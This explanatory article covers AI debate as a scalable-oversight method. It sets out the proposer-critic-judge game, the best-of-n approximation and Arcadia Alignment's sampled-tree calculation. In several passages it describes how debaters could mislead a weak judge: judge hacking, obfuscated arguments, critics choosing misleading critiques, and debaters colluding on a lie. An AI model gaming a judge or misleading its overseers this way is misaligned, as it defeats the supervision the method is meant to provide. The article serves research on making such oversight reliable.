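# Approximating AI debate with finite samples: best-of-n play between a proposer, a critic and a judge

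## The debate game and the ideal play it assumes

AI debate is a method for training AI systems on questions whose answers their supervisor cannot check. One system answers a question, another criticizes the answer, and a judge, who may know far less than either of them, decides which did better. The judge's decision is the reward in training. Debate is a technique for scalable oversight, which aims to let a weaker supervisor give reliable feedback to a stronger system.

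In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method for tasks that are too hard for ordinary human feedback. In the easiest tasks, a person can demonstrate the behaviour and the system imitates it. In somewhat harder ones, such as their example of a robot doing a backflip, nobody can demonstrate the behaviour but people can recognise it. In harder tasks still, a person cannot tell whether an answer is right because any flaw is too subtle to spot, but may still be able to follow the flaw once somebody points it out. For example, someone who cannot tell whether two hundred lines of code are correct can often check the claim that the code prints 6 on a certain input where it should print 4. The objection may itself be mistaken, so the answerer can reply, and the exchange can continue.

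In the 2018 game, two agents see a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge reads the exchange and names a winner. Each agent tries to maximise its own chance of winning, so one side's gain is the other's loss. Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a choice of holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and they continue until neither can add anything that would change the judge's mind. The judge sees only one path through an enormous tree of possible points and counterpoints, not a list of everything relevant to the choice. If both sides choose their moves well, that path is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, an amateur can learn from one game of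 Go between two professionals, because the final score is easy to count even if the moves are too advanced for the amateur to understand.

All of this depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues leave for experiments to test. Where the claim holds, lies tend to lose, so a system that learns to win debates learns to give true answers.

### A way of training, and a way of helping a judge

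The proposal uses debate to train a model. The model plays both sides against copies of itself and is rewarded according to the judge's verdicts, which over many games shifts its weights towards winning moves. After training, the model can answer questions without an opponent or a judge, so any benefit from the debates has to appear in those answers.

Much of the experimental literature uses the same game to measure whether debate helps a judge make better decisions. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people, most of them competitive debaters, to argue over reading-comprehension questions about stories that the judge could not read. One debater had to defend the right answer and the other a wrong one. Judges reached 84% accuracy, compared with 74% when they talked to a single expert who was equally likely to be assigned the right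 answer or a wrong one. No model was trained on the verdicts, so the experiment cannot show what a system would learn from being rewarded for winning. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is closer to training because it tests whether a critic's comments help a weak judge give better reward labels to a stronger model's answers.

Arnesen and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained debaters through self-play, but still assigned one side the right answer and the other a wrong one. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used reinforcement learning to train one model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. When solving a problem, the model could give any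 answer, which is much closer to the original idea.

Best-of-n play falls somewhere between these two uses. In experiments published in 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment trained no models but asked the question that matters for training: if a model selected its answers more and more strongly for their ability to win, would more of them be correct?

### Three forms of the game

Recent experiments mostly use a simpler game than the one of 2018. One player, the proposer, gives an answer, and the other, the critic, sees it and argues that it is wrong. (Some papers call the proposer the generator, or call the two players Alice and Bob.) The drawback is that the critic cannot choose its side and earns its reward by attacking right answers as well as wrong ones. In the original design, both agents may defend the same answer, so neither has to lie.

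The judge reads the question and the exchange and returns a score $J$ between 0 and 1, its probability that the answer is correct. The proposer receives $J$ as its reward and the critic receives $1-J$. The experiments use three versions of the game, which differ only in how many turns come before the judge's score.

In the shortest version the proposer gives an answer $a$ and the judge scores it. There is no critic, so this is the single-player baseline with which experimenters compare debate. A perfect proposer would obtain

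$$\max_a J(a),$$

the score of whichever text the judge likes best, true or not.

If a critic replies with a critique $c$ before the verdict, the ideal value becomes

$$\max_a \min_c J(a,c).$$

The inner part of the formula values each possible answer at the score the judge gives it after the critique that lowers that score the most. In the outer part, the proposer gives the answer with the highest value.

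The longest version lets the proposer speak again with a rebuttal $r$:

$$\max_a \min_c \max_r J(a,c,r).$$

Here the critic has to look for the critique that still does damage after the best available reply, which may not be the one that looks most damaging on its own. Kenton and colleagues label the three versions A, AB and ABA after the order of the speakers, and Arcadia Alignment tests the same three.

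An invented example shows how they can differ. Suppose a judge who reads two programs without comment gives the wrong one 0.9 and the right one 0.7. With no critic, the proposer does better by choosing the wrong program. A critic can point to a real failing input for the wrong program, which cuts its score to 0.1. The critic has no real flaw to report in the right program, but a made-up failing input still cuts that program's score to 0.3, so the right program wins. If a more gullible judge let the made-up input cut the score to 0.05, the wrong program would win again. A rebuttal could fix this. The proposer traces the right program on the made-up input and shows that the output is correct, which raises its score to 0.6, while no reply to the real failing input raises the wrong program's score above 0.2.

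### Why neither side needs to randomise

Neither player in the proposer-critic game needs to choose at random, because the critic moves after seeing the proposer's answer. Many games, such as rock-paper-scissors, do require randomness because both players move at once, and a player who always plays rock loses to an opponent who expects it. In the proposer-critic game, the best critique is a fixed function of the answer, namely whichever $c$ makes $J(a,c)$ smallest for the given $a$. The proposer can foresee that reply for every answer and choose accordingly. Neither player could do better by mixing several moves at random than by always using the best one. A limit on length leaves only finitely many texts, so a best move always exists.

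In a small example, the proposer has two possible answers, each with a different flaw, and the critic has room to describe only one flaw. The judge's score is 0 if the critique describes the flaw in the answer the proposer gave, and 1 otherwise. If the critic has to write before it sees the answer, either side loses by being predictable, so both do best to choose by coin toss, and the average score is ½. If the critic sees the answer first, it can always describe the right flaw, and the score is 0. If the proposer could instead choose its answer after reading the critique, the score would be 1.

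These numbers reflect a general rule that $\max_a \min_c J(a,c)$ is never larger than $\min_c \max_a J(a,c)$. Kovařík and Carey (2019), who gave debate its first detailed game-theoretic model in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, conclude from this that whoever argues second has an edge. In the two-turn game that is the critic, but adding a rebuttal gives the proposer the last word. Kovařík and Carey's model follows the 2018 design more closely than the two-turn game does. Two debaters first choose their answers simultaneously and then argue in turns, and only the first stage can require randomising.

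The argument against randomising assumes perfect players. Irving and colleagues point out that players of limited capacity cannot work out everything the visible text implies, so a game with no hidden information can behave as if it had some.

### What ideal play assumes

The strongest assumption is unlimited search. Each $\max$ and $\min$ ranges over every text the player could have written, including a decisive counterexample that no existing model would find in a thousand attempts. Irving and colleagues say that no practical system can play optimally, and that approximately optimal play is what matters. They could only hope that near-optimal players would sometimes miss arguments but not try to mislead.

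Imperfect search can weaken one side more than the other, which makes it a more serious problem than if it weakened both equally. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that if players have unlimited computing power, the honest side's winning strategy might be to try every possible solution, which no language model can do. They designed protocols in which the honest side can win with little more computation than solving the problem takes, even against a liar with unlimited computing power, provided that the solution comes with a chain of reasoning that people could have checked with enough time. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, address a similar danger, the obfuscated argument, in which a false case is split into so many plausible steps that an honest opponent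 cannot find the bad one. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, conclude that honesty must be the best strategy for both debaters, and that debaters with realistic computing power must be able to reach that state during training.

A second assumption is that the judge $J$ stays the same function throughout, since otherwise there is no single game to solve. Kenton and colleagues freeze their judge for this reason. Irving and colleagues also froze theirs in their experiment, for the further reason that training the judge and debaters together would have required the true answers, which nobody has in the cases debate is meant for.

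The players' interests must also be exactly opposed. Irving and colleagues rejected rewarding both players when both are honest because, with no independent test of honesty, the two could profit by agreeing on the same lie. Rewards of $J$ and $1-J$ meet the requirement because they always add up to one, and subtracting one half from each makes them add up to zero. Practical set-ups depart from this a little. For example, Kenton and colleagues deduct points from a critic that exceeds its word limit, but don't give those points to the proposer.

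These three assumptions settle how perfect players would behave. For the result to be true as well, the judge's errors must not favour lies. In the two-turn game the condition is

$$\max_{a\ \text{correct}} \min_c J(a,c) \;>\; \max_{a\ \text{wrong}} \min_c J(a,c).$$

The correct answer that best withstands attack must keep a higher score than the wrong answer that does so best. This condition restates the claim about lying and refuting for the proposer-critic game. A judge can make many mistakes and still meet it, such as marking every answer down or falling for spurious critiques, as long as the judge marks wrong answers down more. The rules of the game don't guarantee that a given judge meets the condition, so it has to be tested empirically.

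The best-known theorem about debate relies on the same idealisation. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the length of the question. They show that perfect play over polynomially many turns can then decide every problem in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. If the same kind of judge reads a single unopposed answer instead, it can decide only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check once found. The proof assumes that the players have unlimited computing power and that the judge is a faultless algorithm built for the problem at hand. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy for human judges and trained models.

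If the judge's score can only be 0 or 1, then $\max_a \min_c J(a,c)$ equals 1 exactly when some answer scores 1 against every critique. This condition has the same form as the formulas above: "there is an answer such that for all critiques". In the theorem, a two-turn debate decides statements of this form, and each further turn adds another "there is" or "for all".

### Best-of-n, and two kinds of accuracy

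Best-of-n, or Bo(n), means drawing n samples and keeping the one that scores best for the player who chooses. A proposer playing Bo(10) writes ten answers and submits the one with the highest judge score. A critic playing Bo(10) writes ten critiques and submits the one that leaves the answer with the lowest score. At Bo(1), a player submits the first sample the model produces. Drawing more samples makes the selection stricter without changing the model's weights, and experimenters can increase the number for just one player. They usually write n for the proposer's number of samples and m for the critic's.

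Even a small n makes a considerable difference. If the judge would rate one answer in ten very highly, a proposer at Bo(1) submits such an answer 10% of the time. At Bo(10), the chance of having at least one to submit is $1-0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. The same arithmetic applies to excellent answers and to answers that exploit a weakness in the judge, so selecting from more samples can also produce judge hacking, a rise in score without a rise in correctness.

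Proposer accuracy, the probability that the answer the proposer chooses is correct, is easy to confuse with judge accuracy, which is how often the judge's verdict matches the truth. Either can be high while the other is low. Suppose there are ten candidate answers, five right and five wrong, and a harsh judge gives each right answer 0.4 and each wrong one 0.2. If acceptance requires more than 0.5, the judge rejects all ten and is correct half the time, but a proposer who submits the highest-scoring answer is right every time. If instead all ten candidates are wrong and the judge rejects them all, judge accuracy is perfect and proposer accuracy is zero.

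Selection and training only need the order of the scores to be informative. Arcadia Alignment makes this point to defend measuring proposer accuracy, arguing that a fixed and imperfect judge can still improve the answers if its signal is right on average, as an imperfect reward model can in ordinary reinforcement learning. Proposer accuracy also measures what a user would notice, the quality of the answers, since the trained model will later answer without a debate. Judge accuracy is the natural target when people run debates to reach a verdict, as in the study by Michael and colleagues. Proposer accuracy would have been meaningless in that study because the experimenters had decided beforehand who would defend the right answer.

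The proposer's accuracy and the judge's are still related, because a proposer can learn nothing from a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Kenton and colleagues therefore track both. They compare the proposer's final answers with reference answers, and they score the judge by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how well verdicts agree with the truth and is less distorted than plain accuracy when most answers are right or most are wrong. The win rate, which is the average judge score of the chosen answers, is a separate measure, and a high win rate does not by itself show that the answers are correct.

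### Why nobody can compute the ideal value

Search can approximate perfect play when the moves are simple enough. In the experiment that accompanied the 2018 proposal, two agents saw a handwritten digit. One claimed the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing single pixels to the judge, an image classifier that saw six pixels in total. Because each move was just a choice of pixel, Irving and colleagues could approximate best play by simulating 10,000 continuations per move, without training the players. The honest player won on 88.9% of the images, while the same classifier identified 59.4% of them correctly from six random pixels.

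This is not possible with free text, because there are too many possible answers and critiques to search. Language models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a single answer has $50{,}000^{100}$, or roughly $10^{470}$, possible critiques of exactly 100 tokens. There are at least as many possible answers, and finding the inner minimum requires a separate search over critiques for each one. A rebuttal adds another search inside that.

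The judge's score also has no structure that would let anyone skip most of the list. The judge is a language model or a person, and in general, learning how it scores a critique requires showing it the critique. Two critiques that differ in a single number may score very differently if only one of them gives an input on which the program fails. Finding a million harmless critiques therefore does not rule out a damaging one among those not yet tried.

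Irving and colleagues intended self-play training to approximate ideal play. But training takes a lot of compute, and when a run gives poor results, it is unclear whether the debate rules or the learning algorithm's settings were at fault. Sampling is a substitute that needs less compute. The experimenter draws a few dozen answers from a model and a few dozen critiques of each, has the judge score every answer-critique pair, and lets both players choose from these samples.

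## Computing best-of-n play on a sampled tree of answers and critiques

Arcadia Alignment published a calculation of this kind in a 2026 post, *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, which Kenton and colleagues cite as Gould and colleagues. For N answers to a question and M critiques of each answer, the judge scores all N × M answer-critique pairs. These scores are enough to calculate the probability that a proposer of a chosen strength would submit each answer, without generating more text. Proposer accuracy is the sum of these probabilities over the correct answers.

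In the main experiments, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 is both proposer and critic, and N and M are both 50, so each question has 50 answers and 2,500 critiques. The questions are programming problems, grid puzzles and formal proofs. All the critiques of an answer come from the same prompt, so they differ only because the model picks its words partly at random. For programs, the prompt instructs the critic to give the strongest one to three flaws, with a failing input if possible, and never to concede. The critiques vary a lot in quality, and best-of-n selection exploits this variation. The judge gave one wrong program a score of 0.59 after a critique in which the critic looked for a counterexample and found none, and 0.0 after another in which the critic offered one.

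The samples form a tree, with the question at the root, a branch for each answer, and further branches for the critiques of that answer. Each leaf is a finished exchange with a judge score. The calculation starts at the leaves and works back to the root, because how good an answer is for the proposer depends on how the critic responds to it.

### How likely each item is to win

In this procedure, a best-of-n player draws its n items from the pool at random and puts each one back before the next draw. The chance that a given item wins follows from its rank. Sort the N items so that the worst has rank 1 and the best has rank N. The winner has rank r or lower only if all n draws do, which happens with probability $(r/N)^n$. It has rank r − 1 or lower with probability $((r-1)/N)^n$. The difference is the probability that the item of rank r wins:

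$$w_n(r)=\left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^n-\left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^n.$$

At n = 1, each of the N items has a 1/N chance of winning. With 50 items and n = 10, the best item wins 18.3% of the time and the item of rank 25 wins about 0.03% of the time. One of the ten best items wins 89% of the time. As n grows, the probability that the best item wins approaches 1.

The formula is a special case of a result that Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* for any language model with finitely many possible outputs. Best-of-n selects an output with probability $F^n-(F^-)^n$, where $F$ is the chance that a random sample scores no higher than that output and $F^-$ is the chance that it scores lower. When every item in the pool is equally likely, $F = r/N$ and $F^- = (r-1)/N$. The proof assumes that no two outputs have the same score. They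 also note that the formula still gives valid probabilities when n is not a whole number, although it is then unclear how one would draw the samples.

Only the order of the scores matters in this step. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proves that the only effect of a larger n is to pick the winner from higher in the ranking. On average, the winner of n independent samples stands n/(n + 1) of the way up, which is halfway for one sample, two thirds for two, 91% for ten and 95% for twenty. The second sample therefore raises the winner's average position more than the eleventh to the twentieth combined.

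### From critiques to answers

The critic uses the same formula with the ranking reversed. For a given answer a, the critique that leaves the highest judge score has rank 1 and the one that leaves the lowest has rank M. If critique $c_j$ has rank $s_j$ in this order, a critic of strength m selects it with probability

$$q_m(s_j)=\left(\frac{s_j}{M}\right)^m-\left(\frac{s_j-1}{M}\right)^m.$$

The value of the answer is the judge score it can expect against that critic:

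$$V_m(a)=\sum_{j=1}^{M} q_m(s_j)\,J(a,c_j).$$

Once every answer has a value, the proposer ranks the N answers by $V_m$ and selects among them with the weights $w_n$. The true labels come in only now. Let $y_i$ be 1 if answer $a_i$ is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let $r_i$ be the answer's rank by value. Then

$$\text{proposer accuracy}=\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_n(r_i)\,y_i.$$

Replacing $y_i$ with $V_m(a_i)$ in this sum gives the win rate. The labels don't affect which answers the proposer prefers. Experimenters need them only to measure the outcome, so they use tasks such as programming, where hidden tests determine whether an answer is correct.

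As m grows without limit, the probability that the critic chooses the most damaging critique in the pool approaches 1, and $V_m(a)$ approaches the answer's lowest score. If n also grows without limit, the win rate approaches the ideal value $\max_a\min_c J(a,c)$, taken over only the sampled answers and critiques.

### Three answers with three critiques each

Suppose a pool contains three answers, of which A is correct and B and C are wrong, and the judge gives the scores below. With three items and a strength of 2, the formula gives weights of 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9, from the item the player likes best to the one it likes least.

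| Answer | Judge scores after the three critiques | Value at m = 1 | Value at m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.700 | 0.656 |
| B (wrong) | 0.95, 0.9, 0.3 | 0.717 | 0.572 |
| C (wrong) | 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.367 | 0.300 |

B is a persuasive wrong answer. Two of its critiques miss the mistake and have little effect, and the third finds the mistake. At m = 1 each critique has a weight of one third, so B's value is (0.95 + 0.9 + 0.3)/3, or 0.717, slightly more than A's. A proposer with n = 2 then submits B with probability 5/9, A with probability 3/9 and C with probability 1/9. Only A is correct, so proposer accuracy is 3/9.

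At m = 2 the critic leans towards the lowest scores. A's value becomes

$$\tfrac{5}{9}(0.6)+\tfrac{3}{9}(0.7)+\tfrac{1}{9}(0.8)=0.656,$$

and B's becomes

$$\tfrac{5}{9}(0.3)+\tfrac{3}{9}(0.9)+\tfrac{1}{9}(0.95)=0.572.$$

The stronger critic reverses the order of A and B, so A now ranks first and accuracy rises to 5/9. The win rate falls from 0.672 to 0.588 because the critic lowers the value of every answer. If it had lowered every value without changing the order, accuracy would have stayed the same.

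Increasing n makes that order matter more. With m = 2, accuracy rises from one third at n = 1 to 87% at n = 5. With m = 1, the proposer chooses B more often as n grows, and accuracy falls to 13% at n = 5 while the win rate rises from 0.59 to 0.71, which is a small example of judge hacking.

If m can take fractional values, as in the extension that Beirami and colleagues mention, A overtakes B at about m = 1.15, which is less than one extra draw. This happens early because B's lead at m = 1 is less than 0.02, and B's worst critique lowers its score far more than A's worst critique lowers A's.

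### At m = 1 the critic is an average

For a critic at Bo(1), the calculation averages over all M critiques of an answer rather than using just one, since the formula gives each critique a weight of 1/M. With 50 critiques per answer, the value at m = 1 is the mean of 50 judge scores. It estimates how the answer would fare, on average, against a critic that does not select its best critique.

In the example, if the judge read one randomly chosen critique of each answer, B would beat A two times out of three, whenever B's critique was one of the two that missed the mistake. A proposer that always submitted the highest-scoring of the three answers would therefore be right a third of the time. If it ranked the answers by their average scores instead, it would always submit B and never be right. Averaging removes the randomness of drawing a single critique. That randomness helped the correct answer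 here, but with other scores it could just as well have hurt it.

The same holds at larger m. If the two sides played a game at n = m = 10, the proposer would draw ten answers, the critic would draw ten critiques of each, and the proposer would submit the answer with the best remaining score. Its choice would depend partly on which critiques happened to be drawn. In the nested calculation, the proposer instead uses each answer's average score over all such draws. Arcadia Alignment prefers this average to a single draw because it is less noisy.

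Extra critiques therefore have two uses. They can make the average more precise while the critic stays at m = 1, or they can give a stronger critic more attacks to choose from. According to a comment under the post that distinguishes these uses, most of the benefit in these experiments came from averaging, except on programming problems with a rebuttal. Comparing one critique per answer with the best of ten would combine the two effects.

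The critic's selection within a list of scores depends only on their order, but an average also depends on their size. If we take the square root of every judge score in the example, every critique keeps its rank and the critic behaves as before, but at m = 1 A's value becomes 0.835 and B's becomes 0.824, so A leads. A judge that ranks every exchange correctly can therefore still put the answers in the wrong order if its probabilities are too high at one end of the scale and too low at the other. This matters less as m grows, because nearly all the weight then falls on the lowest score and little averaging remains. A weak critic's results thus depend more than a strong critic's on how well the judge's probabilities match reality, and a comparison of the two also reflects this difference.

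At m = 1, the judge still reads a critique before giving each score in the average, and even an unselected critique may point out a real flaw in the answer that the judge would have missed. The single-player baseline has no critic, so it needs a separate score $J(a)$ for each answer.

### One set of samples for every n and m

The formula gives the exact average over infinitely many best-of-n games played with the sampled texts, without simulating them. Estimating the average by playing games with fresh samples would take many model calls. At n = m = 10, one game takes ten answers and a hundred critiques, so a thousand games would take 110,000 calls, and the result would apply only to that one pair of n and m.

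The answers, critiques and judge's scores don't depend on n or m. Changing n changes only the weights on the sorted list of answers. Changing m changes the weights on the critiques, and the answers then need to be sorted again. A single table of 2,500 scores therefore covers all 400 combinations of n and m from 1 to 20. Comparisons between a weak critic and a strong one are also cleaner, because both choose from the same critiques of the same answers.

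Researchers had used one pool of samples for many values of n before anyone applied the idea to debate. *WebGPT* (2021), a paper on a model that answers questions using a web browser, contains an estimator that averages over all groups of n different answers from a pool at least as large as the biggest n of interest. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used this estimator in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) to study how far selection against a learned reward model can go before quality declines. They chose it because it gave less noisy results than repeatedly drawing n samples. Arcadia Alignment cites their work as the basis for its method and adds a second layer of selection for the critic.

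Arcadia Alignment's formula differs from that estimator only in that its player puts each item back before the next draw. With three items and n = 2, the worst item wins only if it is drawn both times, so its weight is 1/9. If the two draws had to be different, the weights from best to worst would be 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The gap is smaller in a larger pool. For the best of 50 items at n = 10, the probability of winning is 18.3% with replacement and 20% without.

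### How the judge scores a leaf

The judge in the main experiments is Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model weaker than the debaters. Its prompt for a programming problem asks whether the program will pass all hidden tests and demands a single word, "yes" or "no". Before a language model produces a word, it assigns a probability to every token it might produce. Arcadia Alignment reads those probabilities instead of waiting for the word, and computes

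$$J=\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes})+P(\text{no})}.$$

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.54, "no" 0.36, and all other words a total of 0.10, the score is 0.54/0.90, or 0.6. Dividing by 0.90, the sum for "yes" and "no", excludes the probability the model placed on words that are not verdicts.

One could also have the judge answer many times and use the share of "yes" answers. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) compares the two methods in general and proves that both approach the same result as the number of runs grows, but that reading the probabilities gives a smaller variance. If the judge's probability of "yes" at a leaf is 0.7, the share of "yes" in eight votes has a standard error of 0.16, more than enough to swap A and B in the example above. Reading the probability takes one pass through the model and avoids this sampling error.

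The method restricts the choice of judge. The experimenters need the judge's token probabilities, so Arcadia Alignment used only open-weight models as judges. The judge also has to give its verdict immediately. A judge that reasons in writing first may reach "yes" after one chain of reasoning and "no" after another, and the probability of the final word reflects only the chain before it. To estimate how likely such a judge is to say "yes" overall, the experimenters would have to run it repeatedly and count how often it does.

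Votes produce coarse scores, which is a problem because best-of-n has to rank answers. Eight votes allow only nine different scores, so at least six of the 50 answers in the single-player baseline must share a score. Ties are likely among the top-scoring answers, which are the ones best-of-n chooses from. Suppose a judge accepts one answer 95% of the time and another 99% of the time. With five votes each, both answers get five out of five in about 74% of cases, so their scores usually don't show which one the judge accepts more often.

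The rank formula needs a small adjustment when scores tie. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) derives the version for a player who breaks ties at random. The tied answers share equally the total probability of winning that they would have had with separate ranks. If ten of the 50 answers tie for first place, then at n = 10 the group wins 89% of the time and each member 8.9%. Raising n brings the group's share closer to 100% but doesn't help choose among the ten, so if six of them are correct, accuracy tends to 60% as n grows. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026), which gives tied scores their average rank, proves that ties can only lower the average rank of the answer that best-of-n selects.

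Critiques make ties between answers less likely. At m = 1, an answer's value is the average over 50 critiques with eight votes each, so it depends on 400 votes and can take 401 values. But a strong critic puts most of its weight on the few lowest-scoring critiques. Many of these may have no "yes" votes, and then both the critiques and the answers can tie again.

Arcadia Alignment tried a reasoning judge with eight votes per exchange on the programming problems, and its conclusions about debate hardly changed. That is reassuring for those problems, because a real training run would probably use a reasoning judge. Kenton and colleagues also take eight votes and use the average as the reward. Their training adds up the effects of many rewards across many questions, so it depends less on the exact order of a fixed list of answers.

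### Adding a rebuttal

With rebuttals, the proposer writes R replies to every critique, and the judge scores each complete exchange of answer, critique and rebuttal. The calculation now starts by ranking each critique's R rebuttals from lowest score to highest and weighting them by best-of-k, where k is the strength of the rebutting player. The weighted average becomes that critique's score. The remaining steps are the same as before. The critic ranks the critiques by these new scores, with the lowest as the best, and the proposer ranks the answers by the resulting values.

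Working in this order means that the critic takes the reply into account, as it does in ideal play. Suppose an answer has two critiques, with three rebuttals each. The judge's scores for the three exchanges are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 after the first critique, and 0.5 each after the second. Lower scores favor the critic. If the rebuttal is picked at random, the expected score is 0.467 after the first critique and 0.5 after the second, so the critic chooses the first. If the proposer's side plays best of two, the expected score after the first critique rises to 0.622 while the second stays at 0.5, so the critic switches to the second.

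The experimenter can still set the three strengths n, m and k independently after sampling. As with the critic, k = 1 means an average over all R rebuttals. Changing k can change the ranking of the critiques, and therefore of the answers, so the experimenter has to recompute the scores from the leaves but doesn't need to generate new text.

### What the tree costs

Arcadia Alignment used 20 rebuttals per critique, so the 50 answers and 2,500 critiques led to 50,000 rebuttals, or about 52,500 calls to the debater model for a single question. According to the post, this costs about $500 per question with Claude Sonnet 4.6, or roughly one cent per call, even through Anthropic's batch service. Judging all the exchanges took about half an hour on one Nvidia H200 processor and cost about $3, because the judge only had to read each exchange and produce one token.

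Nearly all of the cost comes from the last turn. Without rebuttals, the tree has 2,550 calls and would cost about $24 at the same price per call. Another critic turn after the rebuttal, again with 20 samples, would add a million calls and raise the cost to about $10,000 per question. Each added turn multiplies the tree's size by the number of samples at that turn, so the cost grows exponentially with the length of the debate. Arcadia Alignment's main experiments cover 28 questions, and even without the extra critic turn, full trees for all of them would cost about $14,000 for one debater model.

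The price also affected how the debaters played. Arcadia Alignment turned off the model's private reasoning to save money, so the critic had to reason in the text the judge read. It often announced a flaw, worked through it, found that it wasn't a flaw, and moved on to another. By the time it reached a real mistake, the judge had seen several false alarms and was less likely to accept its criticisms. A critic that could check its claims privately would presumably have made better use of the same number of samples.

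With a fixed number of judge evaluations, a longer debate allows fewer candidate moves per turn. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, a follow-up to the 2018 pixel experiment, shows this tradeoff. The judge classifies an image after seeing four of its 36 cells, and in the runs with a trained judge, every form of the game gets 1,296 judge evaluations per image. That allows 36 candidate moves with 36 replies to each in the two-turn game, but only six candidates per turn in the four-turn game. Six is still a sizable share of the 36 cells. The limit is much more severe for free text, where the number of possible texts is practically unlimited. Spread evenly, the 50,000 leaves of Arcadia Alignment's tree would allow about 37 samples per turn in a three-turn debate, 15 in a four-turn debate and six in a six-turn debate.

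Reinforcement learning avoids the full tree by branching at only one turn for each training question. Kenton and colleagues pick that turn at random, play up to it with single samples, draw several alternatives there, and continue each alternative to the end with one sample per turn. The number of calls per question grows roughly in proportion to the length of the debate. However, each sampled answer gets only one critique before the judge votes, and the averaging that the nested calculation does within one question has to happen over the course of training.

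Monte Carlo tree search, best known from programs that play Go, could also save calls in the best-of-n setting. It samples every branch a little at first, then concentrates on the branches that look promising. It would stop sampling critiques of an answer that earlier critiques had already refuted, and rebuttals to critiques that had not weakened the answer.

Arcadia Alignment mentions this option but objects that it would fix the selection strengths in advance. Which branches look promising depends on how strong the players are. In the three-answer example, a search with a very strong critic could drop B as soon as it found the critique that scores 0.3, because A never falls below 0.6. It might then never sample the critiques that leave B at 0.95 and 0.9. Those scores put B ahead at m = 1, so an experimenter who later wanted to know how the proposer would do against the weaker critic would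 have to search again.

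## Other ways to approximate strong debaters by sampling

Several researchers selected debate arguments from samples before Arcadia Alignment built its tree, mostly to get stronger debaters without training them. If a judge is more accurate when both sides submit the best of 16 arguments rather than their first, training debaters to win may also help the judge. In most of these early studies, the experimenters assigned each side its answer, so they measured judge accuracy rather than proposer accuracy.

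The experimenters also had to score each candidate argument. Most earlier schemes took a shortcut by scoring it before any opponent had replied. In the nested calculation, an answer's value already accounts for how much a critic of strength m would weaken it.

### Ranking critiques by helpfulness

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, sampled critiques rather than debate arguments. Their model wrote eight critiques of an answer, which they ranked by helpfulness score, a model's rating of how useful a critique is. They compared three ways of using the critiques to decide between answers. A person could read all eight and judge the answer by the most critical one, considering whether it was valid and how severe a flaw it described, or could read only the critique with the highest helpfulness score. The third method used the helpfulness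 score itself to measure how bad the answer was, without a person.

Saunders and colleagues point out that leaving the person out only works if helpfulness means the same thing for different answers. The most helpful comment on a nearly perfect essay might correct a date, while the most helpful comment on a bad one might show that its main claim is false. Both comments could get the top helpfulness rating even though one essay is far better. Severity ratings would compare the essays more fairly, and Saunders and colleagues say they would ideally have used them. The judge score J(a,c) avoids this problem because it rates the answer in light of the critique, rather than the critique itself.

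They also used critiques to select answers, an early method similar to the proposer-critic game. The same model wrote the answers and the critiques, and human rankings served as the ground truth. Picking the best of four answers consistently beat picking the best of two, but picking the best of eight may have been worse than picking the best of four. Such a decline would fit judge hacking, but the data were noisy, which could also explain it. Saunders and colleagues concluded that their critique models could not reliably tell good answers from bad ones.

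A critic selected for helpfulness acts like a candid reviewer, whereas a critic in debate will choose a misleading critique over a true one if it lowers the score more. Selecting for helpfulness therefore can't show how a judge handles critiques written to mislead. It also gives the answer's author no chance to defend the answer.

### Selecting arguments against a placeholder

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) applied best-of-n to the arguments of two opposing debaters. The questions came from QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long passages. Two copies of Claude 2 read the passage, and each wrote one argument for its assigned answer without seeing the other's. The judge, also based on Claude 2, saw only the two arguments, with each quotation automatically marked as genuine or unverified.

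To pick the best of N arguments, Radhakrishnan chose the one that made the judge most confident in the debater's answer. The judge compares two arguments, so he paired each candidate with a dummy argument that just asserted the other answer, along the lines of "Based on the passage, the correct answer is" followed by that answer. He called this a simplification. A better approximation would generate N arguments for each side, judge every pairing of opposing arguments, and keep the argument on each side that won most often. With 16 arguments per side, that takes 256 judgements instead of 32. Radhakrishnan reported that the simpler version worked well in practice.

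Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used the same method in longer debates. Their debaters argued about science-fiction stories from QuALITY for three rounds, writing simultaneously in each round. Each round, a debater sampled N arguments. GPT-4-Turbo, which could not read the story, scored each argument by the log probability it gave to the debater's answer. For scoring, the opponent's argument in that round was always the placeholder "My answer is the best choice, and my opponent is wrong." From the second round on, the scoring model also saw the real opponent's arguments from earlier rounds. The selection was therefore greedy, since it picked the argument that scored best in the current round without considering what the opponent would say next.

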